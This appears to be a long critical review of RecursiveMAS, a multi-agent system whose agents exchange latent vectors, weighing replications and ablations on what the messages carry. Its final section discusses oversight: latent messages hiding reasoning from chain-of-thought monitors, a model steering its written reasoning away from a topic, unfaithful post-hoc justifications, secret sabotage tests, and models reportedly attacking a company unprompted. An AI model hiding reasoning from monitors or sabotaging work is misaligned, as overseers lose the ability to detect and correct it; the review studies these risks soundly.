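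The researchers varied the number of rounds in training and the number at run time separately for the Light system, and they show the results as a heatmap. They report that systems trained with fewer rounds improved when run for more, and that training with more rounds raised accuracy throughout. The best results came when both numbers were high. They think training teaches the agents to produce vectors that later rounds can refine.

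This is the paper's best evidence that extra rounds help in themselves, but it raises a puzzle about systems trained with a single round. In a single round, the solver sends nothing back to the planner, so the final answer gives the link from solver to planner no training signal. Unless that link was trained in some other way, the planner would receive the output of an untrained link in a second round. Any improvement from running two rounds would then point towards extra computation as the explanation. Zou and colleagues don't discuss this.

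Outside results are mixed. *From Recursion to Convolution* reports a rerun of the Light system with the published links, apparently the same ones for every number of rounds. From one round to three, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4% on MATH500 and from 29.1% to 32.1% on MBPP Plus. The rerun therefore reproduced the gain from extra rounds but not the lead at one round, where the text system was ahead by 1.3 points on both benchmarks. If the links were trained for three rounds, the one-round scores may be lower than the system could achieve with links trained for one.

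In Seddik and Fard's experiments, the gain disappeared. The Scaled system lost 5.8 points between one round and three, mostly because its score on AIME 2026 fell from 86.7% to 60.0%. Excluding AIME, it still lost 1.6 points. These figures are averages over three training runs. Seddik and Fard trained only on the mathematics and medical data and used only 32 latent steps per turn, so their experiments don't exactly repeat the original ones. They note that their one-round Scaled system came close to the original scores, while their three-round systems fell short, especially on AIME, where training runs differed most.

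Seddik and Fard also added new terms to the loss and concluded that larger agents make use of additional rounds. They base this on a growing lead over the system trained with the original loss, but the lead grew partly because that system got worse. Their best Scaled system averaged 75.4% with one round, and none of their three-round systems reached that score.

Seddik and Fard also built a loop with a single model, which comes closest to an agent going over its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B took latent steps, passed the results through a link back to itself and worked on the question again. With the original loss, average accuracy fell from 70.0% with one round to 66.1% with three. With one of the new loss terms, it rose from 70.3% to 72.6%. But the same model scored 72.9% without a loop, and no version of the loop they report did better.

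### Longer turns and different links

Zou and colleagues also varied the number of latent steps per turn in the Scaled system:

| Latent steps per turn | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.3 | 61.4 | 38.1 |
| 16 | 84.9 | 62.0 | 40.3 |
| 32 | 85.2 | 62.8 | 40.7 |
| 48 | 85.6 | 63.6 | 41.4 |
| 64 | 86.8 | 64.1 | 42.0 |
| 80 | 86.8 | 64.2 | 42.5 |
| 96 | 86.5 | 64.5 | 42.2 |
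| 112 | 86.9 | 64.3 | 42.6 |
| 128 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 42.6 |

With no latent steps, the system scored about the same as its solver alone, and on GPQA-Diamond both scored 61.4%. Taking 128 steps added between 3.0 and 4.5 points, nearly all of it within the first 80. The latent steps helped here, but each one gives an agent more computation and also makes its message one vector longer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Letting agents take 80 steps but pass on only the last 16 vectors would have been more informative.

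The levelling off is also hard to interpret. The vectors may have settled, as they would if they were being refined. It could equally reflect the training, because Seddik and Fard's version of the system was trained on messages of at most 80 positions. If Zou and colleagues used the same limit, the outer links would never have learned to translate longer messages. They also don't say how many rounds they used for this experiment, and the scores don't quite match their main results for any number of rounds. If they used only one, the extra steps would have stopped helping while extra rounds still did, which would count against the idea that any kind of added computation would help.

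More latent steps don't help in every system. *LatentLens* (2026) tested LatentMAS, which has no trained links, and found that its average accuracy with Qwen3-8B fell from 81.2% with one step to 65.4% with ten. Most of that fall came from the fixed matrix that LatentMAS uses to convert hidden states. Without the matrix, accuracy stayed above 81% however many steps the agents took. But with the smaller Qwen3-4B, long runs of latent steps did harm even without the matrix, and the later vectors held less information about the question. Seddik and Fard got a similar result with trained links. In single runs of the one-round Scaled system, longer messages lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, the opposite of what Zou and colleagues found.

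The comparison of link designs comes closer to a test of whether content matters:

| Link design | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 84.4 | 63.2 | 40.1 |
| One layer with residual connection | 86.7 | 65.3 | 41.4 |
| Two layers | 85.6 | 64.5 | 40.5 |
| Two layers with residual connection | 88.0 | 66.2 | 42.9 |

Adding the residual connection raised scores by about two points on average, and adding the second layer raised them by about one. The links are tiny next to the language models, so all four systems do nearly the same amount of computation. Yet the best design beat the worst by 3.1 points on average, about as much as the Scaled system gained from two extra rounds. How well the links convert the vectors therefore affects the results, and extra computation alone can't explain them. But Zou and colleagues changed the inner and outer links together,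 so better inner links might have improved each agent's own latent steps without improving the information passed between agents.

### The problem about 2^24

The main example of self-correction is a MATH500 problem about counting the whole numbers n greater than 1 for which 2^24 is a perfect nth power.

If 2^24 = k^n, then k must be a power of 2, say 2^m. That gives 2^24 = 2^(mn), so mn = 24, and n must divide 24. The divisors of 24 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24. Leaving out 1, there are seven.

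With one round, RecursiveMAS answered 6. Its written solution correctly derives mn = 24 and lists all eight pairs of m and n. The stated next step is to discard pairs in which n is 1, which should remove only m = 24, n = 1. But the list that follows also omits m = 1, n = 24, leaving six pairs instead of seven. The system answered 7 with both two and three rounds, and the three-round solution was somewhat shorter.

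Zou and colleagues say on the project page that the latent loop reframed the problem by writing 2^24 as 2^(mn), but the one-round solution already contains that equation. Its approach was right. The mistake came when the solver miscopied a list while writing its final text, after the latent steps were over.

In a three-round run, the solver writes only once, at the end, so it never writes the answer 6 and then reconsiders it. The three solutions come from three separate runs, probably with different links. Because runs usually vary, the one-round system might well have answered 7 on a second attempt. To see a revision, one would need the solver to write an answer after each round of a single three-round run, without passing that text to the other agents.

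The text system also answered 7, and its plan already identified the answer as the number of divisors greater than 1, so this example doesn't show an advantage for vectors. Zou and colleagues describe early mistakes followed by correct answers as a common pattern in their case studies, but this is the only such comparison they print, and they don't say how often the reverse happens.

### A picture of the final answers

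Zou and colleagues also offer as evidence a set of plots based on 500 questions from all their subject areas. They took the reference answers and the system's answers after one, two and three rounds, and looked up the embeddings of both in the solver's input layer. They reduced these to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. In the plots, the generated answers are visibly offset from the reference answers after one round but largely overlap them after three. The researchers conclude that the system refines its latent vectors from round to round.

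But the plots show the final written answers, not latent thoughts. The input layer's vectors are also a poor measure of whether an answer is right, because each token gets the same vector wherever it appears. A solution to the problem about 2^24 that gives 6 as its final answer uses nearly the same tokens as one that gives 7, so the two could be plotted very close together. The plots mostly compare wording. Since the training loss rewards wording like that of the references, the clouds could move together because more rounds of training made the solver's style more like theirs. The clouds can also overlap even if individual answers lie far from their own references.

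### Models that linger near almost-correct answers

The evidence that answers change inside a loop is better for single looped models. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, a study from William Gilpin's group at the University of Texas at Austin, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) read out a model's current answer after every loop, which the 2^24 example does not do.

They tested four kinds of published model: Equilibrium Reasoners, Fixed-Point Reasoning Models, the Tiny Recursive Model and Parcae, a looped language model with 140 million parameters. They also trained small looped transformers of their own. The tasks were Sudoku, mazes, visual puzzles and arithmetic. None of the models is a multi-agent system, and all are much smaller than any agent in RecursiveMAS.

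For each puzzle, Lai and colleagues started the model from many slightly different vectors and counted the loops until its answer stopped changing. On easy puzzles, nearby starting points took similar numbers of loops. On hard ones, a tiny change in the starting point could multiply the number of loops, and maps of the loop counts had fractal borders.

The researchers traced the delays to saddle points, places in latent space that draw the model's vectors in from some directions and let them escape slowly in others. When they read out the answers there, they found near misses, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or maze routes that ran into a dead end. The model would stay near one of these for a while, then move on, sometimes to another wrong answer, before reaching its final solution.

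This is much closer to repair than anything in the RecursiveMAS paper, since a single run goes from a wrong answer to a right one. One of the group's own models also shows how this ability can develop. Early in training, it settled on the nearest solution, which was usually wrong. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong solutions were no longer stable, and the model began to leave them. Because training can keep the vectors from staying at wrong answers, such a model may not need a separate step to check for errors, and its refinement is hard to distinguish from repair.

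The study offers less evidence on how often extra loops correct a wrong answer. Lai and colleagues left out cases in which fewer than 90% of the starting points led to the model's final solution, or more than 1% were still changing at the loop limit. Their results therefore cover only puzzles on which a model nearly always reaches the same solution. Other looped models can get stuck permanently. According to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, another small puzzle solver, stays at the first stable point it reaches, which may be a false solution.

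Movement in the vectors isn't a reliable sign of revision either. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) found that two looped puzzle solvers can keep oscillating near a solution. Removing the oscillation at that point made the vectors settle sooner without changing the answer. In one of the models, removing it before the answer had stabilised made the results worse.

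If RecursiveMAS behaves like these models, a fixed limit of three rounds is a poor fit for hard problems. Some runs would stop near an almost-correct answer that they would have moved past in a few more rounds, while others would continue after reaching their final answer. Stopping the loop once the answer no longer changed would help with the easy cases, but it could also end a run that was only temporarily stuck on an almost-correct answer.

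It is unknown whether the comparison holds. Models such as the Equilibrium Reasoners learn to settle on a solution, whereas nothing in RecursiveMAS's training requires its vectors to settle. This would be fairly easy to check. Zou and colleagues published scores for no more than three rounds, but the loop could run for 50, with the solver writing out an answer after each one, because from the second round on it applies the same computation to whatever vectors are in the planner's slot.

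## Outside experiments on what latent messages carry

Only one outside group, Seddik and Fard, has examined the content of RecursiveMAS's latent messages. They retrained its Light and Scaled systems and inspected the vectors that pass between the agents. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) and *LatentLens* examined messages in LatentMAS, the untrained predecessor. The RecursiveMAS rerun in *From Recursion to Convolution* measured accuracy, tokens and time but did not examine the messages.

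Results for LatentMAS apply only partly to RecursiveMAS, because the two systems pass different information between agents. As a language model processes text, it stores a key vector and a value vector in each layer for every position, which later positions use through attention. LatentMAS passes this whole store, called the KV cache, to the next agent, which can therefore use the earlier agents' instructions and copies of the question as well as their latent thoughts. RecursiveMAS passes only the last-layer hidden states from the latent steps, after a trained link has converted them.

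### Another question's message

Zhang and Emu replace the message as it enters the receiving agent and change nothing else. In their four settings, the receiver gets no message, the sender's message about the current question, the sender's message about a different question from the same test set, or a message it generated itself about the current question with a matched amount of computation.

The message about a different question has the right form and roughly the right length, but its content is irrelevant. Any gain it brings must come from something other than what the sender worked out about the current question. The total effect of communicating therefore splits exactly into two parts:

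(this question's message − no message) = (other question's message − no message) + (this question's message − other question's message)

The last part is the value of relevant content. Zhang and Emu measured both parts with 40 latent steps per agent, using four different irrelevant messages for each question and averaging the results. The effects in this table are in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions | Runs | Total effect | Irrelevant message | Relevant content |
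|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-4B | 60 | 1 | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B | 40 | 1 | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Qwen3-4B | 100 | 3 | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Qwen3-8B | 60 | 2 | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Qwen3-4B | 80 | 2 | −0.6 | −3.0 | +2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Qwen3-8B | 40 | 2 | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.6 |

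On MATH500, communicating helped Qwen3-4B solve a net nine more of the 60 problems. More than half of that gain also appeared when the message was about another problem. Relevant content accounts for the other 6.7 percentage points, or about four problems. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 12.5 points, so the content probably helped, but the benefit could be large or very small. For Qwen3-8B, relevant content added less than one correct answer per 40 problems, and the interval includes zero.

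Even the 6.7 points may overstate how much the sender's reasoning contributed. If the replaced part of the cache includes the sender's prompt, a message about the current problem also gives the receiver a second copy of that problem.

Zhang and Emu don't explain why an irrelevant message would help, but their set-up suggests two possible reasons. First, the cache may contain the sender's instructions to plan or criticize, which are the same for every problem and might be useful in themselves. Second, the message may help the receiver finish within the length limit. Zhang and Emu ran the models in thinking mode, cut answers off at 2,048 tokens and counted any answer without a readable result as wrong. Thinking about competition problems often takes more tokens than that, so any message that got the receiver to finish sooner would raise the score.

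On GSM8K, the total effect of −1.0 points for Qwen3-4B is the sum of two larger, opposing effects. An irrelevant message lowered the model's score by 6.2 points, and relevant content raised it by 5.2. Neither interval includes zero. With Qwen3-8B both estimates had the opposite sign, so these results give no general rule about which effect dominates.

Comparing the sender's message with one the model generates itself tests whether a separate sender helps. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did 2.0 points better with its own message than with the sender's, though the interval includes zero. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B did 10.0 points better with the sender's message, with an interval from 2.5 to 20.0. The total effect there was also 10.0 points, so the model's own message about the right problem did not improve its score, while the sender's messages about wrong problems raised it by 8.1 points. This would be surprising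 if a message's value lay mainly in its content, but it may be chance, since the test used only 40 problems and a single run.

With samples this small, none of the intervals that Zhang and Emu show for relevant content or for the separate sender rules out an effect of more than one point. The study does establish that a gain from adding a latent channel is weak evidence that the receiver used what the sender had worked out.

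### The same agents without the vectors

*LatentLens* compares LatentMAS with a version that has the same agents and prompts but no latent steps. A planner, a critic and a refiner process their prompts, and the final agent can still draw on the cache of those prompts when it answers. In ordinary LatentMAS, each of the first three agents also takes 20 latent steps. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and programming, in percent:

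| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77.1 | 79.1 | 82.2 |
| All agents' prompts, no latent steps | 79.2 | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| LatentMAS | 72.9 | 64.2 | 56.9 |
| Agents exchanging text | 80.6 | 83.0 | 85.7 |

The extra prompts alone raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points over a single agent. Adding the latent vectors then lowered it by 6.2, 17.4 and 27.4 points.

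A comparison with a single agent can hide such a loss. On GSM8K, LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B scored 90.1%, higher than one agent (87.8%) but lower than the version with prompts alone (90.7%). Zou and colleagues rely on the same kind of comparison for three of their four arrangements of RecursiveMAS, comparing the group with a single member.

Programming accounts for much of the drop in accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MBPP Plus fell from 74.3% to 26.5%. Out of 378 answers, those without usable code, because of a syntax error or because the test program couldn't find the code, rose from 35 to 207. Programs that ran and failed rose only from 62 to 71, so the vectors seem to have disrupted the writing of code more than the reasoning behind it. On the other five benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 2.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 4.5 for Qwen3-8B.

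### The untrained conversion matrix

LatentMAS, like RecursiveMAS, has to convert hidden states before a model can take them as input. It does this with a matrix that it calculates from the model's own weights, without any training. A language model has two vectors for every token in its vocabulary. One is the embedding, in a table W_in, and the other is an output vector, in a table W_out, which the model compares with the hidden state to score that token. LatentMAS looks for a single matrix W_a that turns every output vector into the matching embedding, so that W_out W_a is as close as possible to W_in:

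W_a = (W_outᵀ W_out + λI)⁻¹ W_outᵀ W_in

This is the least-squares solution, with a very small λ to keep the inverse stable. The reasoning is that a hidden state that strongly predicts a token should resemble that token's output vector, so the matrix should convert the state into something like the token's embedding.

Some models, including Qwen3-4B, use the same table for both purposes, so W_a is almost exactly the identity matrix and changes almost nothing. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B have two separate tables, and no single matrix comes close to converting one into the other. *LatentLens* reports a relative error of 0.92 for both models. A matrix of zeros would have an error of 1, so W_a recovers very little. LatentMAS then rescales each converted vector to the average length of an embedding, so a badly converted vector enters the model at full size.

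The researchers removed the matrix but kept the rescaling. They also replaced the vectors with zeros, and with random numbers of the same overall length:

| What the agents feed back in | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No latent steps | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Vectors converted with the matrix | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| Vectors without the matrix | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| Zeros | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| Random vectors | 43.2 | 81.4 |

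For Qwen3-8B, the matrix explains nearly the whole loss. Without it, real vectors did no better than random ones or zeros, so there is still no sign that their content helps. Qwen3-4B is sensitive to what it receives, since random vectors cut its accuracy almost in half. Real vectors did far less harm than random ones, but zeros were better than either. Bad conversion can't explain why real vectors did worse than zeros, because the matrix does almost nothing in that model.

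The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could identify a question's subfield, such as organic chemistry, from the planner's vectors. They used 191 questions from GPQA-Diamond and scored the classifier from 0 to 100. With Qwen3-8B, the classifier scored 47.1 using the latent planner's first vector, slightly better than the 43.7 it scored using the first vector from a planner that writes text. With 20 vectors, the score rose to 62.1 for the text planner and fell to 22.6 for the latent planner. The 20 latent vectors included the first, so its information was still there. The later ones apparently added more noise than signal for a classifier trained on so few examples.

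These results come from one set-up, mostly with a single random seed, and other groups' scores for LatentMAS differ widely. *LatCom* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used LatentMAS as a baseline on the same seven benchmarks, with 40 latent steps and a different arrangement, in which mathematics, science and code agents send messages to a fourth agent. LatentMAS averaged 75.9% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 79.6% with an 8-billion one, slightly better than agents exchanging text. The larger model scored 73.5% on MBPP Plus, with no sign of a collapse, although this version of LatentMAS also used a conversion matrix. *SkillMem* (Zhu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that LatentMAS scored only 72.4% on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B and 18.0% on GPQA-Diamond, which is worse than guessing.

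The comparisons within LatentLens are more reliable than its absolute scores, because they all use the same set-up. But the collapse of the larger models may not be typical of LatentMAS.

### Latent messages can carry an answer

It would be wrong to conclude from all this that latent messages are empty. *Beyond Final Accuracy* provides good evidence that they can carry a great deal. In its experiments, three copies of a model first solve each question independently. One of them then gets a message from another and may revise its answer. The researchers adapted LatentMAS's channel for this purpose and compared it with text and with revision without any message. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B's revised answer on MedQA was right, in percent:

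| Message | Receiver was wrong, sender was right | Receiver was right, sender was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 98.3 |
| Sender's answer only | 38.8 | 80.2 |
| Sender's full text | 80.2 | 42.2 |
| Latent | 69.8 | 32.8 |

A receiver given a latent message usually ended up right when the sender had been right and wrong when the sender had been wrong. This would be unlikely unless the vectors carried the sender's conclusion. But the receiver was bad at judging when to accept that conclusion, and its good and bad revisions nearly cancelled out. Full text did better in both columns.

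The sender in this experiment had already solved the question and could pass on a finished answer. A planner that has taken a few dozen latent steps may not have one yet.

### What training the link changes

*LatentLens*'s most damaging finding concerns LatentMAS's matrix, which RecursiveMAS replaces with a trained inner link that does the same job. Zou and colleagues could therefore reasonably reply that they have fixed this fault. *LatentLens* tests only LatentMAS and leaves trained channels to future work.

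That reply doesn't cover the result for Qwen3-4B, where latent steps did harm even though conversion wasn't the problem. Like Qwen3-4B, the Scaled system's critic, Llama3.2-3B, uses one table for both purposes, so Qwen3-4B is the closer comparison for it. Training might prevent this kind of harm too, since extra latent steps helped in Zou and colleagues' own tests.

No published study appears to have run the LatentLens control on RecursiveMAS, and the control would need some adapting. RecursiveMAS doesn't pass on the earlier agents' prompts, so removing the vectors leaves the solver working alone. Zou and colleagues' test with zero latent steps comes close to removing them. It showed that the solver does better with the vectors than without them, but not whether the vectors' content matters, which Zhang and Emu's swap would show.

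Training makes this test more important, because the outer links can also lower their loss by sending vectors that help with any question. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this in LatCom, which trains a network to compress several agents' latent thoughts into one message. One loss term is meant to stop the network from learning vectors that trigger answers regardless of the senders' thoughts. Another penalizes the network unless the right message helps the receiver more than a message from a different example. Zou and colleagues' loss has no such term.

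### Messages that look alike

Seddik and Fard found signs of this problem in RecursiveMAS itself. They trained the outer links on the final answer alone, as Zou and colleagues do, and plotted the messages for 200 training questions in two dimensions. The messages formed dense clusters, but the questions within a cluster had nothing obvious in common. The tightest cluster, between the planner and the critic, included questions about a trigonometric series, the refraction of light through a prism, a bound particle in quantum mechanics, a combinatorial game, a recurrence relation and a construction with real numbers. The messages for these six spanned only 2.8% of the plot's width. Overall, questions in the same cluster shared hardly more vocabulary than questions picked at random.

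One would expect such clusters if the links had learned to send much the same message for many questions. But a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the differences between vectors with thousands of entries, and a solver might be able to use differences that the plot doesn't show. Seddik and Fard also inspected only representative training runs.

They argue that colliding messages must lower accuracy. If two questions with different answers produce the same message, the solver has to assign the same probabilities to both, so it can't give both correct answers a probability above 50%. But this assumes the solver sees only the message. In RecursiveMAS its prompt also contains the question, so it can answer both correctly with identical messages, or with none. Collapse is therefore better evidence that the messages carry little information about the question than that they lower accuracy.

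Seddik and Fard also examined what the messages do contain. They scored each vector against the receiving model's vocabulary, as if the model were about to write a word, and compared the ten highest-scoring tokens with the sender's prompt and intended output. Messages trained on the answer alone matched the prompt relatively more and the output less than messages trained with the new losses described below. The receiver already has the question, so repeating it wastes space. The measure is rough because a vector can hold information that doesn't correspond to any word.

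In another test, the solver received the improved plan as text, written by the much larger model that prepared the training data. It did better with this text than with the vectors from answer-only training. But the larger model had seen the correct answer, so part of the gap comes from a better plan rather than from the use of text.

### Four extra losses

Seddik and Fard propose to train the messages directly. They keep the loss on the final answer and add a further loss at every handover, so that the planner's link no longer has to learn everything from an error signal that starts at the solver. They call the method REST and define four such losses:

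- *Causality* penalizes a message if the receiver's predictions differ from those it would make after reading the sender's text.
- *Minimality* rewards a message from which the receiver can reconstruct the sender's output, and penalizes one from which it can reconstruct the sender's prompt.
- *Separability* pushes each message away from the messages for the previous 64 training examples.
- *Stability* requires that a small additional network can estimate from the message how uncertain the sender was about its own words.

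They report that these losses raised RecursiveMAS's accuracy by 3.5 points on average, and by 7.5 at best. The average covers each loss alone, one pair and all four together, on both systems. It takes Light after one round and Scaled after three, the rounds at which the new losses helped each system most. The paper's full tables give a more mixed picture, in percentage points:

| Added loss | Light, one round | Light, three rounds | Scaled, one round | Scaled, three rounds |
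|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | +3.8 | +2.5 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| Minimality | +3.1 | +1.0 | +3.1 | +6.9 |
| Separability | +1.4 | +0.6 | −11.6 | −2.5 |
| Stability | +2.3 | +0.9 | −17.8 | +3.1 |
| Causality and minimality | +2.4 | +3.2 | +2.6 | +7.5 |
| All four | +3.1 | +3.7 | −1.6 | +6.8 |

The average gain over all 24 results is 1.2 points. Causality and minimality show gains in every column, averaging 2.9 and 3.5 points. Extra rounds mostly reduced the gains for Light and increased them for Scaled, but as the scores by round showed, the larger gains for Scaled came in large part from the baseline getting worse.

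Separability is the loss that directly prevents collapse, and with it the messages for the six unrelated questions spread across 56% of the plot. But it made the Scaled system less accurate after both one round and three. Seddik and Fard tried other weights for the one-round system, and even the best of them lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. Keeping messages apart is evidently not enough to make them useful, and their similarity may not have been what limited the system's accuracy.

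Some of the gains may also have little to do with information in the messages about the question. After answer-only training, the system reached a final answer on 73% of questions, compared with 95% with the new losses. On a physics question about telling two energy levels apart, the answer-only system gave a wrong letter with no working, while a system trained with REST worked through the physics and chose the right one despite an arithmetic slip. In the one-round Scaled system, accuracy largely followed the length of the solver's text. Stability shortened it by 43% and separability by 32%, and both did badly, while minimality lengthened it by 14% and did best. Messages can evidently change how much the solver writes, and they need no information about the question to do so. Length doesn't fully explain accuracy, because stability also shortened the text after three rounds and still gained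 3.1 points.

Seddik and Fard compared their losses with two older ones that train vectors to imitate written reasoning. In the one-round Light system, the older losses added 3.3 and 3.2 points, nearly as much as causality. Most of the benefit for Light therefore seems to come from supervising the messages at all. The choice of loss mattered more for Scaled, where one older loss added 0.1 points and the other subtracted 4.4.

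### The retrained system beside the original

The answer-only results double as a replication of RecursiveMAS. Seddik and Fard also tested each model without any system around it. They call this their text baseline, but it involves no exchange of text between agents. For Scaled, the scores compare with those of Zou and colleagues as follows, in percent:

| Benchmark | Solver alone, Seddik and Fard | One round, original | One round, retrained | Three rounds, original | Three rounds, retrained |
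|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 79.1 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 88.2 | 86.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 81.1 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 90.0 | 82.7 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 62.5 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 66.2 | 59.1 |
| MedQA | 83.8 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.1 | 40.1 | 39.0 | 42.8 | 33.5 |
| Average | 72.9 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 66.5 |

With one round, the scores are within about four points of each other on every benchmark. The shortfall with three rounds comes mostly from AIME 2026, LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond.

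The difference may lie in the training. Seddik and Fard trained for 20,000 steps with four examples per step on roughly 2,000 questions, so the links saw each question about 40 times. The Scaled system memorized the training set. Stopping earlier didn't match the results they got with their new losses, but they report this only for one round, where there was little accuracy to recover. Overtraining could still explain some of the three-round results.

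In Seddik and Fard's tests, the solver alone averaged slightly more than the whole retrained RecursiveMAS system, under nearly the same limits on answer length that Zou and colleagues used. The solver also scored higher than it had in the original paper. On AIME 2026, for example, it solved 90.0% of the problems, against 76.7% in that paper. On the four benchmarks where both groups tested it alone, Seddik and Fard's average is 69.4%, and the published average for three-round RecursiveMAS is 68.8%. Scores from two laboratories aren't strictly comparable, but these results make RecursiveMAS's published lead over the solver look less secure.

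MATH500 is the exception. The solver working alone scored 79.1%, and in the one-round system it scored 87.7% with answers of about the same length. The links clearly helped on this benchmark, and swapping in messages from other questions would be most informative here.

### What the planner knew

Scaled is a poor test of whether knowledge passes between agents, because its solver is by far the strongest of the three models on most of the benchmarks and has little to learn from the others. Light is a better one. Its solver is a specialist in mathematics, and its planner, Qwen3-1.7B, knows much more about medicine and Python. Seddik and Fard's scores for the models alone make it possible to check whether that knowledge reached the solver:

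| Model or system | MedQA | MBPP Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| Critic alone | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| Solver alone | 28.4 | 33.1 |
| Light, retrained, one round | 28.9 | 32.5 |
| Light, retrained with the causality loss, one round | 30.0 | 33.9 |
| Light, original, three rounds | 31.7 | 37.4 |

Even in Zou and colleagues' own results, the system scored within about four points of its solver and far below its planner. On these two benchmarks, a user would get much better results from the planner alone.

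Something other than the vectors may have kept the solver from benefiting from the planner's knowledge. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the text version of Light scored about the same as the solver alone on MedQA and lower on MBPP Plus, so receiving the planner's messages as text didn't help the solver either. The planner proposes steps rather than giving its answer, and a small model trained for mathematics may be unable to follow a medical plan in any form.

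## Latent reasoning in later systems and human oversight

When agents exchange text, anyone with access to the system can read their messages. If a planner misreads a medical case, or proposes to pass a programming test by tampering with it, its message to the critic will probably show this. In RecursiveMAS, as Zou and colleagues designed it, the agents produce no text until the solver's last turn.

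RecursiveMAS poses little danger because its agents are small models that answer exam questions. The worry is that developers might use the same design with far more capable models that act on their own.

### Why hidden messages could weaken oversight

The case against exchanging vectors rests on four premises:

1. People and monitoring software catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and would miss part of it if they saw only the model's actions.
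2. Models write this reasoning down because they can't solve hard problems without it.
3. Agents that exchange vectors can do such reasoning without writing.
4. No other method of inspection yet makes up for the lost text.

About forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere defend the value of readable reasoning in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They describe monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious passages, so that developers can block or review what the model does next. They call the method imperfect but promising enough to deserve more research.

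Monitoring models' chains of thought has already had some practical use. According to Hashim (2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*), OpenAI reported in 2025 that it helped catch misbehaviour while training a model. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Fortune that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

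Actions alone can expose an agent that deletes files, but they reveal much less about a model that deliberately does badly on a test, because it looks the same as one that can't do better. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that could read the chain of thought generally did much better than monitors that saw only actions. But when the testers told Astra to secretly sabotage OpenAI's code, monitors that saw its actions did better than those that saw only its reasoning. Exchanging vectors wouldn't hide actions of this kind in RecursiveMAS, because its tool-caller still has to write its code and search queries in text.

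The second premise holds because one pass through a model's layers can do only a limited amount of computation, so on difficult tasks a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) calls this a lucky accident for safety and lists a shift towards latent reasoning among the threats to it.

RecursiveMAS removes this need to write. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses a threshold, proposed by Fabien Roger of Anthropic, that can be used to judge by how much. Roger counts a model as relying mainly on text if information never goes through more than 100,000 operations in a row without being put into words. He estimates that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations. RecursiveMAS's agents have roughly a third as many layers, so 256 latent steps take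 about 35,000 operations, and the 640 steps of a run with m = 80 take about 85,000. Both are under the threshold, but the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objects that a limit on hidden depth achieves little unless it is very low.

The agents have room for hidden reasoning but may not use it. The outside experiments leave open whether RecursiveMAS's messages carry much information about the question. If they carry little, hiding them does little harm to human oversight, but there is also less reason to send them. The harm would grow as the messages became more useful.

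### Written reasoning can mislead too

Giving up text matters less if the text is unreliable, and there is good evidence that it often is. OpenAI reports that monitors can learn substantially less from Astra's chain of thought than from that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing. In a few tests, the gap remained even when the two models wrote equal amounts. In one set of health questions, the testers made a change that shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning justified them in a way that seemed independent of the change.

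Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. The testers paired ordinary questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. In one case, the testers asked which official had the nickname "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

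This weakens the case for text, but text is still less opaque than vectors. Astra could presumably answer that question from memory. When a task required reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide that reasoning in text about something else, and it concludes that evasion may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without a chain of thought. Agents that exchange vectors might not have that limit, because they can take hundreds of steps before any of them produces text.

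RecursiveMAS's solver writes a chain of thought at the end, which a monitor could read. But if the solver took its conclusion from the critic's vectors, the text could be a plausible justification written afterwards, much like Astra's answers to the health questions.

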